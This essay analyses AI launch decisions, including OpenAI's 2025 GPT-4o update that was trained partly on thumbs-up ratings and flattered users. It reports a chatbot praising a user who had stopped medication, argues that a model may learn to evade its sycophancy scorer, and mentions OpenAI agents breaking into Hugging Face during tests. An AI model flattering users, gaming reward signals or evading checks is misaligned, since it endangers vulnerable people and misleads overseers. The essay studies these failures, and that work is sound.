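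A hazard can also arise when two companies' products are used together. The Volvo in Tempe came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched them off during self-driving tests because their radar might interfere with Uber's. The NTSB describes a British test by Thatcham Research that recreated the encounter with a dummy and a standard car of the same model. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. After the crash, Uber worked with Volvo to solve the interference, changed the frequency of its own radar, and settled which system would take priority if both started braking. The solution required knowledge from both companies. If a warning had reached only one of them, that company might have just explained why the automatic braking had to stay off.

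A contract can partly close the gap between vendor and deployer by requiring the vendor to announce any change that might alter the system's answers, and to give the deployer time to repeat its tests before users see the new version. It can also name the person who must find the cause of each serious complaint, whichever organisation receives it.

A deployer can also run a simple check of its own. A scripted chatbot should only give replies from its script. If someone at NEDA had asked Tessa the same few open questions every month and compared the answers with the approved text, they would probably have noticed the new feature before Maxwell did.

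## Testers' judgement against favourable user data

NEDA and Cass could each blame the other for what Tessa told Sharon Maxwell, but OpenAI had nobody else to blame for the GPT-4o update it released in April 2025. It had trained and tested the update itself and heard its own testers' doubts. Unlike NEDA and Uber, it also had a trial in which real users tried the new version and liked it. Those deciding on the launch had to weigh these favourable results against the impressions of a few experienced staff.

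### How the update came to flatter

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers with several reward signals. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals affect how the model behaves.

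The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. An example with invented scores shows how the weight of that signal could matter. Suppose a user asks about a risky business plan. An honest answer gets 8 out of 10 from the main signal but only 4 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 7.6 to 6.3. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.4, and the model learns to flatter.

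OpenAI believes that something like this happened. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

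### What the testers noticed

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how OpenAI chose the version of ChatGPT it released. They and their colleagues at *The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates, and OpenAI then A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH, and one member told the reporters that it had felt off.

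According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific complaint, that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion in the channel never reached the formal test results. The messages would probably settle the question, and they may still become public. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State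 Probe* (2026).

Even in the newspaper's version, the testers complained that the chatbot flattered people and kept conversations going. Neither account mentions a tester predicting that it would encourage someone to stop taking their medication.

OpenAI considered the warning. It says it had to choose whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that it launched because the users who tried the model liked it. It now calls this "the wrong call" and says it should have paid closer attention, which suggests that it discounted the warning. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because OpenAI hasn't published any pre-launch estimate of the risk.

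### Four days in April

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. Users complained right away. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more serious reports. One user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

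On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

That version, GG, dated from late March and also flattered people. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases. A crisis during a conversation also doesn't prove the chatbot caused it.

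### Why the user data looked stronger than it was

OpenAI had three favourable results: good offline evaluations, an acceptable safety evaluation and a win in the A/B test. The first two had almost no bearing on the testers' complaint, because the offline evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy and the launch-blocking safety evaluations focused mostly on malicious users. A sycophantic model that was otherwise sound would have been expected to score well on both. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of its pre-launch review.

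Sycophancy improved the new version's A/B test results, because the test measured whether people liked that version and used it more, and people tend to like being agreed with. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two later experiments in which people who had used a sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They were also more likely to say they would use the chatbot again, which an A/B test would count as a success.

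Suppose a version that is better wins its A/B test 80% of the time, and one that only flatters users more wins 90% of the time. A win is then very slight evidence that the new version is more flattering rather than better. OpenAI could have known in advance that flattery can win such tests. A 2023 Anthropic study, cited by Georgetown Law, found that models of human preferences often favoured well-written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones.

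OpenAI's own research also gave it a reason to be careful about measuring success by how many users return each day. With a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be partly because lonely people use a chatbot more, but a rise in use still isn't clearly good. The findings appeared online in March, a month before the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at OpenAI thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI did not act for months on the safety researchers' idea of suggesting a break during very long sessions.

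The A/B test was not an independent check either, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn users' approval and then tested it by measuring that approval. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, OpenAI had also trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of comparisons in which users chose between two answers, which is nearly what a side-by-side preference test measures. If the model had learned to please people without helping them, it would have scored well on the test for the same behaviour. Choosing the most popular of several candidates made this worse, because the most flattering candidate had a good chance of being the most popular.

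Averages hide rare harms as well. In an A/B test with 10,000 people in each group, a new version might raise the share of satisfied users from 70% to 72% but seriously harm one user in 1,000, or about 10 people in the group that gets it. Some of them might press thumbs up, for instance if the chatbot had just told them they were a prophet. Even if all 10 pressed thumbs down, they would lower the satisfaction rate by only 0.1 of a percentage point. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two groups of this size by about two-thirds of a point, so nobody reading the averages would notice the harm. At the same rate, 500,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would be seriously harmed.

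The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, but it is the right order of magnitude for the share of users who are vulnerable. In a sample of conversations after August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about seven in 10,000. If a new version doubled that rate, an A/B test would need about 34,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. OpenAI could easily have run a test that large, but someone would have had to count the cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

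A short test would miss harms that build up slowly, even with careful counting. OpenAI admitted in its first explanation that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may be no worse off after a week of compliments, but may have left their job after three months of being told they have made a great discovery.

### The case for launching

OpenAI's decision to release the update was more reasonable than it looks now. The testers' description of the model as "slightly off" included neither a probability nor a specific harm, so nobody could compare it with the threshold for acting on a warning. The testers knew the old version better than anyone, so almost any change of personality might have felt wrong to them at first, which would mean a high false-alarm rate. OpenAI was also updating GPT-4o every few months and could not have stopped a release each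 time an employee felt uneasy.

Overruling customers on a matter of taste is also uncomfortable for a company. The testers were judging whether the model seemed helpful and respectful, and the users in the A/B test apparently thought it was. A warmer chatbot may also help some people. One man told *The Wall Street Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it soon restored the old model for paying subscribers.

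A chatbot update is also easier to withdraw than most products, and OpenAI restored the old version within days. Launching and watching for complaints would have been a sensible way to find out whether the testers were right if the update could do no worse than irritate users for a few days. But OpenAI could not withdraw the advice it had already given to someone who had stopped taking their medication. Staff had some reason to suspect more than irritation, because company leaders had been getting strange emails since March from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman had asked colleagues to look into it.

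### Cheaper options than cancelling

These arguments are good reasons not to cancel an update over a vague remark, but much weaker reasons to release it to everyone within two days, because OpenAI could easily have learned more first.

The easiest step would have been to ask the testers for examples. Someone who feels that a model is off can usually find five answers that show it. If the model had praised a bad idea in all five, the complaint would have been specific enough for someone else to check.

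OpenAI could then have measured the problem with a short targeted evaluation, and it didn't need to invent one. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, Georgetown Law points to two public datasets, and OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, already included a rule against sycophancy. Suppose staff had given both versions 100 prompts in which a user proposes something foolish or dangerous. If the old version approved of 15 of the plans and the new one of 40, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tries. Writing the prompts and reading the answers might have taken a few people two or three days.

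The comparison might have been less clear in practice, because the old version was presumably GG. If GG had approved of 35 plans and HH of 40, the difference could easily have been due to chance, and a manager might have concluded that nothing had changed. OpenAI would therefore also have needed a fixed limit, such as approval of no more than 10 plans in 100, which GG might also have exceeded.

A slower rollout would have limited the damage even if nobody knew what was wrong. If OpenAI had first given HH to 1% of its weekly users, 5 million people would have had it instead of 500 million. At the invented rate of one serious harm per 1,000 users, that would mean 5,000 cases instead of 500,000. Since complaints began almost immediately, 5 million users would probably have exposed the flattery within a few days. The other 99% would have waited a week for somewhat better answers.

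But a slow rollout only works if users complain, and those most at risk may be enjoying themselves. OpenAI replaced GG after about four weeks of general use, and was still willing to bring it back. A slower rollout would probably have caught HH, whose flattery was obvious, but catching a model like GG would take a targeted evaluation or a count of worrying conversations.

### What OpenAI promised

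In May 2025 OpenAI announced six changes to how it reviews models:

- to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to let qualitative evidence alone block it
- to run early trials with volunteers for some launches
- to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- to test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
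- to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations

Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently. More evidence has appeared since, mostly about the tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the August launch, reports two measurements of sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages likely to elicit it, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. OpenAI also randomly sampled GPT-5's answers in early A/B tests and found 69% less sycophancy in answers to free users and 75% less in answers to paying users. These tests corrected the central mistake of April by measuring the unwanted behaviour as well as what people liked.

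OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. If the same kind of score also produced the test results, those results were not independent either, and the model may partly have learned to avoid what the scorer recognises. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection. It accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement for now, but argues that it is more dangerous in the long run because people will stop noticing it.

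Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 report in *The Wall Street Journal*, describes two somewhat reassuring outside studies. In one, researchers including some from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. In the other, Transluce, one of the organisations that now assess models inside OpenAI, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. Neither result rules out flattery too subtle for the researchers to recognise.

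OpenAI has also broadened its tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, added an evaluation of emotional reliance, and in 2026 the company began using simulated users that adapt to the model's answers. These simulations should detect some problems that emerge only in long conversations.

### Launches since the promise

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on offline tests about self-harm and disallowed sexual content. OpenAI released it anyway, explaining that it had seen no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm during online trials and that ChatGPT had other safeguards against sexual content. The company promised to keep monitoring the model and to investigate why the offline and online tests disagreed.

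This decision was better supported than the one in April 2025, because the online trial tested for the harm itself. The offline conversations were also deliberately difficult, so a high failure rate on them doesn't mean a high failure rate in ordinary use. But OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations about self-harm the online trial included, and a small trial could miss even a doubling of rare failures.

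OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gave much the same explanation two months later. Some scores for emotional reliance had fallen, but the drops were not statistically significant, and online trials showed no increase in bad answers. OpenAI was still investigating why the offline and online results differed. The table gives the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's rules in three of its difficult offline tests.

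| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 83.6% | 93.6% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| Sexual content | 93.2% | 94.0% | 85.7% | 80.6% |
| Gore | 84.4% | 76.6% | 86.7% | 70.3% |

OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with the model just before it, and found significant declines for sexual content and gore but not for self-harm. Over two launches, however, the share of failures on self-harm rose from 6.4% with GPT-5.2 Instant to 12.2% with GPT-5.5 Instant, though it was higher still with GPT-5.1. If a company compares each model only with its predecessor, it can miss small declines that add up to a large one. Digital Trends reports that on the newer simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's recent models followed its policies in roughly 99% of answers, up from 86% for an earlier model.

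There is much less evidence about the promise to act on qualitative signals. Neither of the 2026 system cards has a section on sycophancy or reports what hands-on testers thought of the model's personality. OpenAI has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But this doesn't show that a tester's unease alone could stop a launch. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, citing declining traffic, although *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm.

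OpenAI may have delayed a model over hands-on testers' unease without outsiders learning of it. It could make the promise easy to check by adding a few lines to each system card on what these testers objected to and what the company did in response.

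## Experts who can advise but cannot stop a launch

The testers who disliked the GPT-4o update worked at OpenAI and had used the model at length. In 2025, OpenAI also formed a council of outside experts to advise it on users' well-being. In January 2026, the council reportedly objected unanimously to a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI shelved the plan in March, but the council's objection may not have been the reason.

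### The council and the adult mode

OpenAI had been considering erotic content since at least May 2024, when it published a document that raised the possibility of allowing it "in age-appropriate contexts", according to Michigan Public (2024). Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, told NPR that users should have as much control as the law and other people's rights allow. She ruled out deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people.

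In August 2025 Sam Altman still presented restraint as a point in OpenAI's favour. When a podcast interviewer asked about decisions that were best for the world but not for winning, he replied that OpenAI hadn't "put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet". He acknowledged that erotica would bring in revenue but said it conflicted with the company's long-term goals, according to SoylentNews's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting.

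OpenAI described its new council the following month in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The members would advise on product, research and policy decisions, but OpenAI would remain accountable for its choices. OpenAI introduced them on 14 October in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). They included psychologists from Hunter College and Northwestern University, a researcher on young people's use of social media, and a former paediatrician who had run a large health foundation. Some of them had already helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. Belanger (2025), in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, pointed out that none of the eight members specialised in suicide prevention, even though a recent lawsuit had accused ChatGPT of acting as a teenager's "suicide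 coach".

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that he had not told his staff beforehand. Critics of the plan included the businessman Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Altman replied by comparing the plan to society's rules for R-rated films and wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", according to Fortune (2025). A second Fortune article (2025) noted that sexual content had drawn people to AI tools since 2022, and that the companies that embraced it early ran into legal trouble and abuse.

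The council had held its first formal session the week before. OpenAI's account of that session doesn't mention erotica, so it is unclear whether members had a chance to comment on the feature before Altman publicly promised it.

### The January meeting

The fullest account of what followed is a *Wall Street Journal* report from March 2026, republished by the *Hindustan Times* as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. Council members had already expressed strong reservations about the adult mode when OpenAI told them it was going ahead anyway. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the members were unanimous and furious when they met the company's representatives in January. The members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the sexual chats. One member said OpenAI risked creating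 a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

The Decoder writes that the council "voted" against the feature, but the *Journal*'s description of the meeting mentions no vote. A vote wouldn't have bound OpenAI, but it would have left a dated record of what the members objected to and how strongly. Outsiders have only the recollections of anonymous sources.

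The eight members heard the same briefing and could influence one another, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than eight independent warnings would be. But OpenAI had chosen them and had worked with several of them on parental controls. It presumably did not pick people who object to everything, so their false-alarm rate was probably low.

The objections also matched what OpenAI's own staff had written. According to documents the *Journal* reviewed, employees had identified risks of compulsive use, emotional overreliance, a drive towards more extreme or taboo material, and less time for offline relationships.

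OpenAI took some account of these concerns. It planned to allow erotic text but not erotic images, voice or video. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and to remind users that they need people in the real world. OpenAI also planned to monitor the feature's long-term effects, good and bad. It has not published an estimate of how likely it thought the harms were, so it is unclear whether it discounted the council's warning or thought other reasons outweighed it.

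### Minors classed as adults

The warning about minors was the easier of the two to check. OpenAI uses a system that predicts whether a user is under 18 from how they use ChatGPT. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that at one point the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 would be classed as adults.

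Most of them would presumably not look for erotica. If one in 20 tried it in a given week, adult mode would have about 600,000 underage users. Cutting the error rate from 12% to 1% would reduce that to 50,000. OpenAI told the *Journal* that its system performed about as well as the rest of the industry's and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. Even if that is true, the industry's usual error rate could be too high for this purpose, because starting a sexual conversation with a teenager does more harm than showing them the wrong advertisement.

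OpenAI could have missed fewer minors by treating more users of uncertain age as minors, but this would have restricted more adults. Some adults were already complaining that the system took them for teenagers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. If those adults could prove their age with an identity document, they would lose only some time and privacy.

Later reports are less specific about the error rate. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) puts it at about 10% and takes this to mean that the system could misclassify one user in ten. An overall error rate is a poor measure of how many minors the system misses. If one user in ten is a minor, a system that labels everybody an adult is wrong only 10% of the time but misses every minor. The 12% in the *Journal* is more useful because it is the share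 of minors that the system missed.

### Dependence among adults

Extra months of engineering could have answered the council's objection about age checks, but not its objection about emotional dependence, which can also affect adults whom the system identifies correctly. To answer that second objection, OpenAI would have needed research on how these conversations affect people, or a different product.

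OpenAI's study with MIT had linked heavy use of ChatGPT to worse outcomes, which was some evidence for the concern, but the study wasn't about erotica. Erotic chats might make people more attached to the chatbot, or they might be a harmless pastime for most users, like reading romance novels.

In January, OpenAI planned to launch the feature and then monitor it. But users may take months to become dependent, and those who do may object if OpenAI withdraws the feature, as users did when the company first replaced GPT-4o.

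### Why OpenAI backed down

In early March OpenAI postponed the adult mode. A spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to focus on work that was a higher priority for more users, such as intelligence and personality. He said OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults, but "getting the experience right will take more time". The *Journal*'s sources said that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay.

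Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had put the feature on hold indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed this and told the newspaper that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that OpenAI thought there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" on the subject. OpenAI gave AFP no further details, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

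Reporters have given five possible reasons for the reversal, and some rest on better evidence than others.

| Possible reason | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers | All the members objected in January | Unnamed people, in Hindustan Times |
| Staff | Employees listed risks and doubted that the feature suited OpenAI's mission; one senior employee left | Internal documents; the *Financial Times*; the employee |
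| Investors | Some thought the profit too small for the risk to OpenAI's reputation | Two unnamed people, in The Next Web |
| Technical trouble | Age checks missed minors, and models wrote illegal scenarios | Unnamed people; OpenAI defends its error rate as normal for the industry |
| Change of focus | OpenAI moved staff and money to core products such as coding assistants | OpenAI's public statements |

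The council's objection was not enough on its own to stop the launch, which OpenAI was still planning in early March after hearing the objection in January. OpenAI might have dropped the erotic chatbot even without the council, because the chatbot was probably one of the easiest projects to cut. In the same week, the company shut down its video generator Sora, and it was cutting other projects that it called "side quests".

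A change of focus is also a convenient explanation, because it doesn't require a company to admit that a product was dangerous. But OpenAI also said in March that it wanted research on long-term effects before the launch, whereas in January it had planned to study them afterward. That is close to what the council's warning about dependence called for, but it doesn't prove that the council changed anyone's mind, since staff had raised the same concern and research is easy to promise.

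OpenAI had technical problems besides age checks, according to two people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. It had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it hard to reverse this selectively. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. If this account is right, OpenAI could not have released the promised feature on time even if every adviser had approved.

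The Next Web's own reading is that investors may have been decisive. Investors had a recent example of what could go wrong in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Grok has looser limits than ChatGPT, and its users flooded X with images it had altered to undress real people, some of them minors. Thubron writes in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that xAI faced threats of legal action and bans in some regions, and had to change the product. Futurism also mentions a lawsuit in which plaintiffs accuse xAI of fostering an environment that let child sexual abuse material spread.

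Engadget reports that this controversy added to investors' worries about the adult mode. The two cases were not very similar, since OpenAI planned to allow only text, which can't be used to alter a photograph so that a stranger appears undressed. But a scandal at a competitor is easier to picture than a psychologist's forecast of dependence. A scandal also visibly harms the company, while much of the harm from dependence would fall on users.

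The five reasons are also connected. Investors feared for OpenAI's reputation partly because the feature might hurt people, which was the advisers' objection. The *Journal*'s article appeared in March, shortly before OpenAI announced the indefinite hold. Once newspapers were repeating the phrase "sexy suicide coach", the advisers' objection was a risk to the company's reputation. The council may therefore have had more effect through a leak than through its meeting, though no source says so.

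Some opponents of the adult mode worked at OpenAI. The senior employee who left over the feature told the *Financial Times* that AI "shouldn't replace your friends or your family". Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, also spoke against it and was later dismissed. OpenAI says it dismissed her over an allegation of sex discrimination, not because of her objections. TechRadar reports that she calls the allegation "absolutely false". The timing looks suspicious but doesn't establish which account is true.

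As of early September 2026, the adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT's limits on erotic content remained, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column. OpenAI now also uses its age prediction to switch users it predicts are under 18 to a version for teenagers. In this version, the model should not call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*. Specialists complain that OpenAI has published no error rates for these predictions, according to 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения*, a Ukrainian news report in Russian. Without those rates, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the system still misses 12% of minors.

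### What an advisory role changes

The council's earlier work on parental controls seems to have gone well. OpenAI says members' comments shaped the tone of the alerts parents receive. Mental health clinicians had a larger effect on how ChatGPT answers people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 experts and reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65% to 80%. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but they suggest it can take expert advice seriously.

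In both cases OpenAI had already decided to do something and asked how to do it well, but with the adult mode, the council was questioning whether OpenAI should offer it at all. Such advice is most useful before a company announces the product. In September, OpenAI could have dropped the idea without anyone noticing. By January, Altman had publicly promised the feature and the company had missed its December date, so cancelling it would mean publicly reversing itself.

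Advisers also need to see the evidence. OpenAI's announcement promises the council regular check-ins and meetings but doesn't mention test results. Without them, an adviser can say only that age prediction will let some minors through, and a product manager can reply that some always get through. If the adviser has seen the 12% figure, they can ask what rate OpenAI would accept and why, so the argument is about a number that engineers can reduce.

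Council members could also estimate how common dependence on ChatGPT already is if they could see how often people in long conversations describe it as a partner or say they have stopped seeing friends. OpenAI would have to protect users' privacy, but counts and anonymised examples would probably be enough. Without them, the council has to judge ChatGPT from published research, news reports and what the company chooses to present.

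Advisers who cannot enforce their advice may also hold some of it back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's own safety researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team for reminders that users take a break. A council that meets a few times a year has the same problem. Staff may stop listening if members object to everything, but members who save their objections for the worst cases will let smaller harms pass. The council's anger in January did make its priorities clear.

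OpenAI said in October that it would share what came out of its work with the council, but it did not promise to publish the members' advice. Neither of its two announcements requires anyone at the company to answer that advice in writing. Outsiders can find out who the members are, but not what they recommended or whether OpenAI followed it.

### Mathematicians who publish their advice

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an unreleased model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, and that the company was working with outside mathematicians on how to communicate such results. OpenAI had approached some of them about setting up an external advisory board, but they instead formed an independent group, with OpenAI's agreement, and invited others to join.

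The group, AGMAI, has nine members and, like the Expert Council, can advise companies but has no power over their decisions. But its members accept no payment, offer advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics, and publish their recommendations on their own website. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public or whom they consult, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical support.

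Eight days after OpenAI's announcement, AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), for which it had collected more than 600 replies from mathematicians. AGMAI first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use, then recommends how to release results if they continue. For instance, it recommends that companies say how they chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty their models failed to solve.

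A company can reject all of these recommendations, but because they are published, readers can compare each one with what the company later releases. That comparison is impossible for the Expert Council's advice. Publishing the recommendations also protects the members who made them, because nobody can mistake their participation for approval.

The comparison is somewhat generous to the mathematicians. They were advising on how to release results, which involves fewer secrets than an unreleased consumer product and much less risk of a death. They can also ask their colleagues for opinions, whereas the Expert Council may be discussing plans that OpenAI wants to hide from competitors. If every sceptical remark became public, companies might tell their advisers less. A council could reduce that problem by publishing its advice after the decision, or by publishing only its conclusions, without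 confidential details.

Formal independence doesn't guarantee trust either. Hairer wrote his post partly because of what he calls a "torrent of misinformation" about the group's relationship with OpenAI. The group's public request that companies stop doing what OpenAI had just done is probably more convincing evidence of its independence than any description of its rules.

### Should advisers be able to say no?

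OpenAI can reasonably argue that the people who answer for a decision should make it. A launch affects users, employees and investors in ways that a psychologist may know little about, and outside advisers, unlike OpenAI's executives, face few of the consequences if they are wrong. The Next Web reports that the company was facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors.

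This kind of accountability works best for harms that lead to lawsuits. A family can sue over a death, but a man who gradually stops seeing his friends because he prefers a chatbot is unlikely to sue, and might say he is satisfied with it. Executives who respond to legal risk will probably pay more attention to underage access than to dependence, even if dependence does more harm in total.

Giving the council a veto would raise other problems, starting with how many members should have to object to block a launch. Suppose each of eight members independently objects to 10% of harmless features and 60% of harmful ones. If any one member could block a launch, the council would stop nearly every harmful feature but also 57% of the harmless ones. If all eight had to agree, it would stop almost no harmless features but fewer than 2% of the harmful ones. Requiring five votes would do much better,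 stopping 59% of harmful features and well under 1% of harmless ones. Real advisers influence one another and share blind spots, so actual results would be less clear-cut.

Companies would also adapt to a veto, perhaps by appointing more agreeable members, defining features so that they fall outside the council's remit, or having no council. A council that can only advise may be able to recruit harsher critics, because the company risks less by inviting them. This is an advantage only if their advice has some effect.

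Altman also argued that adults should be free to use AI as they like. Adults read erotic novels and watch explicit films without consulting a psychologist, and most come to no harm. Smaller companies that attract less scrutiny already sell erotic chatbots, so OpenAI's refusal may send some adults to products with weaker safeguards. The council's objection could look paternalistic when applied to an adult who wants a sexual fantasy and understands that a machine is writing it.

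That argument is strong against a permanent ban on erotic text, but it is a much weaker defence of launching with an age check that might miss one minor in eight, because Altman was defending the freedom of adults. It also assumes that users can judge the risk for themselves, which is hard when OpenAI itself says the evidence is lacking. Unlike a film, a chatbot can reply to users by name and adapt to what keeps them talking. A company that earns money from continued use has a reason to underestimate that difference.

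The most serious objection to councils without power is that they make a product look safer than it is. A parent who read OpenAI's announcement in October 2025 would have seen researchers from Harvard Medical School, Northwestern and Georgia Tech beside a statement about their shared commitment to making AI "supportive and safe", and might reasonably have assumed that the researchers would have some say over sexual content. If a company would appoint the same council whether or not it meant to listen, the council's existence is not evidence that the product is safe.

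OpenAI said in both announcements that it would make the decisions itself, so careful readers had fair notice. Council members can also do some good without winning every argument, as they seem to have done with parental controls. Resigning in protest would remove their names from the product, but they could do it only once, and the next feature would go ahead without them. If they stay, they lend OpenAI their reputations while the public has no regular way to learn when they disagree. In this case, the public learned of the disagreement two months later, because somebody told a newspaper.

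## Deadlines and the cost of raising a concern

The public learned of the council's objection to the adult mode because somebody told a newspaper, and learned of warnings from OpenAI's own staff the same way. In September 2026, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They worried that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time.

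### Two emails and the answer

The article first appeared in *The New York Times*, and DT Next carries a fuller text. The reporters saw messages in which the employees explained their concern. They probably also saw the executives' reply, since they describe an exchange, but the article doesn't say so outright. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the workers, who spoke anonymously and without permission. Two employees also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that each time the company dismissed them or acted too slowly.

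Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the *Times* that the company takes all such concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them and has slowed some of its AI development. He didn't dispute the exchange in the comments the *Times* reported.

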